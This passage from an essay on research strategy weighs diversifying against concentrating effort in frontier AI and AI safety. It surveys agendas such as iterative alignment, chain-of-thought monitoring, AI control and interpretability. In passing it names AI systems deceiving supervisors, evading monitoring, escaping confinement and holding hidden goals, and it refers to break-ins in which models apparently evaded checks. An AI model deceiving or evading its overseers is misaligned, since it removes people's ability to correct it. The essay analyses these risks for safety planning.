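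They do accept Zollman's broader finding that a temporary variety of opinion helps. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever maintains a variety of theories can also stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a good one.

People seem to face a similar trade-off. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which someone in the group found the best solution in 44.1% of trials when members couldn't see one another's answers, and in 33.3% when they always could. The average answer was worse without communication, because members with poor answers couldn't copy good ones. Groups whose members saw one another's answers only every third round got most of both benefits. A company could copy this fairly cheaply by letting teams work separately for a few months before comparing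 results.

Frontier AI resembles the difficult version of Zollman's model in some ways. There are only a few large developers, each can afford only a few of the largest training runs, and they keep many of their results secret. Yet they have all chosen much the same approach. In the model, some doctors believe in the new drug from the beginning, and poor communication helps that belief survive. Poor communication can't create a belief that nobody has, so secrecy won't do much to increase variety among companies that hire from the same small group of researchers.

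### The case for concentration

Some approaches need a minimum amount of funding to produce useful results. Suppose a convincing test of an AI design costs $1 billion, and a company has $3 billion for research. It can test three designs properly, but if it divides the money among six, it may get six ambiguous results and have no better idea of which to choose.

Talent may be even harder to divide than money. If only 20 people in the world are good at some part of the work, four teams of five may achieve less than one team of 20. Once the plutonium gun had failed, Oppenheimer needed most of Los Alamos to make implosion work. Materials can also run short. According to the Department of Energy, fully committing to all four routes to fissile material posed serious problems even for a high-priority project. The magnets for the electromagnetic plant would have needed so much copper that the Army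 borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute.

Concentrating on one approach also saves time when people already know enough to choose. A company that keeps funding three approaches after one has clearly won slows down the winner. Competition doesn't produce a sensible spread of approaches by itself. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that competing firms may duplicate one another's work too much. Each company considers its own chance of winning and ignores how little another similar attempt adds to the overall chance of success.

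These are strong arguments against funding every approach equally, but weaker arguments for funding only one, because the first test of an alternative often costs much less than the main programme. In 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper whose larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

However, a small test is useful only if it predicts what will happen at a larger scale. Developers can use scaling laws to make that prediction for language models, but they often have nothing comparable for a new design. Neural networks did badly in small tests for decades. An alternative to language models could therefore fail a test because the idea is bad or because the test was too small. If developers couldn't tell which, Nelson's third condition, that early work greatly improves the estimates, would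 not hold.

### How AI companies spread their bets

Frontier developers don't publish how they divide their computing power between language models and alternatives. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, among other things. That would be enough to fund many small tests of unusual ideas, though most of the experiments were probably meant to improve language models.

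In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team, Superalignment, over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. A company can evidently struggle to protect resources for a second line of work when the first is growing quickly.

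Google used to have two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain had developed the transformer, and DeepMind was better known for reinforcement learning, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, saying that a single team with Google's computing power would make faster progress. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. Concentrating its efforts in this way probably helped Google to catch up with OpenAI.

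It's harder to say what Google lost. Both laboratories were already training large language models, so the merger mostly ended duplicate work. But separate teams can correct each other even when they share an approach. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. This overturned a recommendation from Jared Kaplan's 2020 scaling research at OpenAI, which much of the industry had followed. The merged laboratory also still works on other problems, such as predicting the structure of proteins, so a single organisation can maintain some variety.

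The best-known evidence that AI research has narrowed comes from a 2020 study of the topics of AI papers by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos. They found that the variety of topics had recently stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than purely academic research but more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what has happened since. It also measures topics, which don't reliably show whether papers share assumptions.

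Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, think the field concentrates too much on building a single very capable model. They blame scaling laws, which show how to improve one model, and benchmarks, which rank individual models. They prefer varied teams of AI agents, because varied groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They base their argument on theory and the history of science, and don't measure how much effort goes into single models.

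Their proposal shows how hard it is to tell whether two approaches are really different. A varied team of language models may solve problems that a single one can't. But if Yann LeCun is right that text contains too little information, a team of models trained on text has the same weakness as each of its members. The proposal doesn't assume that progress means a better single model, but it still depends on language models being the right thing to build with.

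Some companies do rest on different assumptions. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he proposed. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting more on new research than on scale, though it hasn't published its methods. It had raised about $3 billion by the end of 2025. A year later, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments had reached about $900 billion. Money raised and spending commitments aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the alternatives have a very small share of the industry's money. That might still be enough for the early stages, when Nelson would have wanted to test them.

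### How safety research spreads its bets

Safety research looks much more varied at first. The Shallow Review, an annual survey of the field by Arb Research, describes dozens of research agendas. Its website also lists 13 fundamental problems and counts how many agendas address each one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives these figures for some of them:

| Problem | Agendas |
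|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A capable system could get past monitoring software | 13 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| The plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

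An agenda can count towards several problems. The top three problems account for 62% of the 128 matches across all 13. A low count doesn't prove neglect, since the list reflects one school of thought and some of its problems may not be real. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says it mostly captures legible work on legible problems, so it may miss the research Wei Dai worries about.

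The number of agendas doesn't show how much work goes into each. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. The post-training teams at most large developers do this. This approach depends on many assumptions: that language models may scale to AGI without being very dangerous along the way, that progress is smooth, that models don't develop hidden goals, that they can't easily deceive people at the first attempt, and that training a model to do what people want also stops it from doing what they don't want.

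The survey also records how bad a situation each agenda is meant for. Iterative alignment and chain-of-thought monitoring are for the average case. AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developer, is for the worst case, as is reverse engineering, which tries to work out exactly how a model produces its answers. The field therefore has some approaches in case its favourite assumptions are false, but most staff seem to work on the average case.

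### Anthropic's easy and hard cases

In its 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic planned for three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing methods would be nearly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate case, safety would be achievable but take a great deal of scientific work. In the pessimistic case, nobody would be able to make such systems safe in time, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and persuade the world to stop building them. The company called its research a portfolio and said it wanted to find out which case was true.

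This was unusually good planning by the standards of the ten-approach example, because the pessimistic case denies an assumption the rest of the plan depends on. Anthropic also recognised that the pessimistic case might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so encouraging results would not rule it out.

Anthropic's later publications focus much more on the intermediate case. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, covers measuring capabilities and alignment, understanding what models are thinking, monitoring them, supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and resisting attacks. Nearly all of it is about how to make advanced models safer, with very little on how researchers could tell that no method would work. But Anthropic says that the list isn't comprehensive, doesn't describe the company's own work, and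 includes directions the company lacks the capacity to pursue, so the list doesn't show how Anthropic divides its staff.

Some of what Anthropic already does would help in the pessimistic case, including its stress-testing of alignment methods and its support for a coordinated pause. Its Risk Reports could also become the kind of warning that the 2023 plan described. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have stated publicly which results would convince it that it was in the pessimistic case. Without such a statement, a researcher who finds that a method has failed will naturally try to develop a better one, much like someone who keeps trying new arrangements of dominoes on the mutilated checkerboard.

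### Which alternatives rest on different assumptions?

Safety approaches are easier to compare by what has to be true for them to work:

| Approach | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Training for good behaviour also prevents hidden bad behaviour |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Models reason in words that reflect what they are doing |
| AI control | Safeguards can hold a model that is trying to get round them |
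| Reverse engineering | People can understand a model well enough to find hidden aims |
| AI that doesn't act on its own | Such systems will be useful enough for people to choose them over agents |
| Slower development | Companies and governments will cooperate and can check on one another |

AI control is a real alternative to iterative alignment because it can work when alignment has failed. But control, monitoring and ordinary testing all assume that a model can't recognise and evade all the checks at once. The July 2026 break-ins therefore weakened the case for several approaches.

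The first four approaches also assume that developers will keep building agents much like today's and will have enough time to make them safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drops part of that assumption. In June 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If such AI works, it might replace some agents or help to supervise them. LawZero began with about $30 million, which is enough for early research but far too little to train a frontier model.

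Slower development differs most from the rest, because it could reduce the danger even if every technical method on the list proved inadequate. It could also give those methods more time. But it doesn't solve the technical problem by itself, and it depends on political cooperation, which may be no more likely than a technical solution. Someone who thinks cooperation has only a 10% chance could still reasonably put a good deal of effort into it, for the same reason that the 4% approach was worth including among the ten.

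A funder could look for shared assumptions by asking every applicant which single discovery would make their approach worthless. Applicants who name the same discovery count as one approach for this purpose, however different their methods look. Some won't be able to name one, and a reviewer from outside the field might help them.
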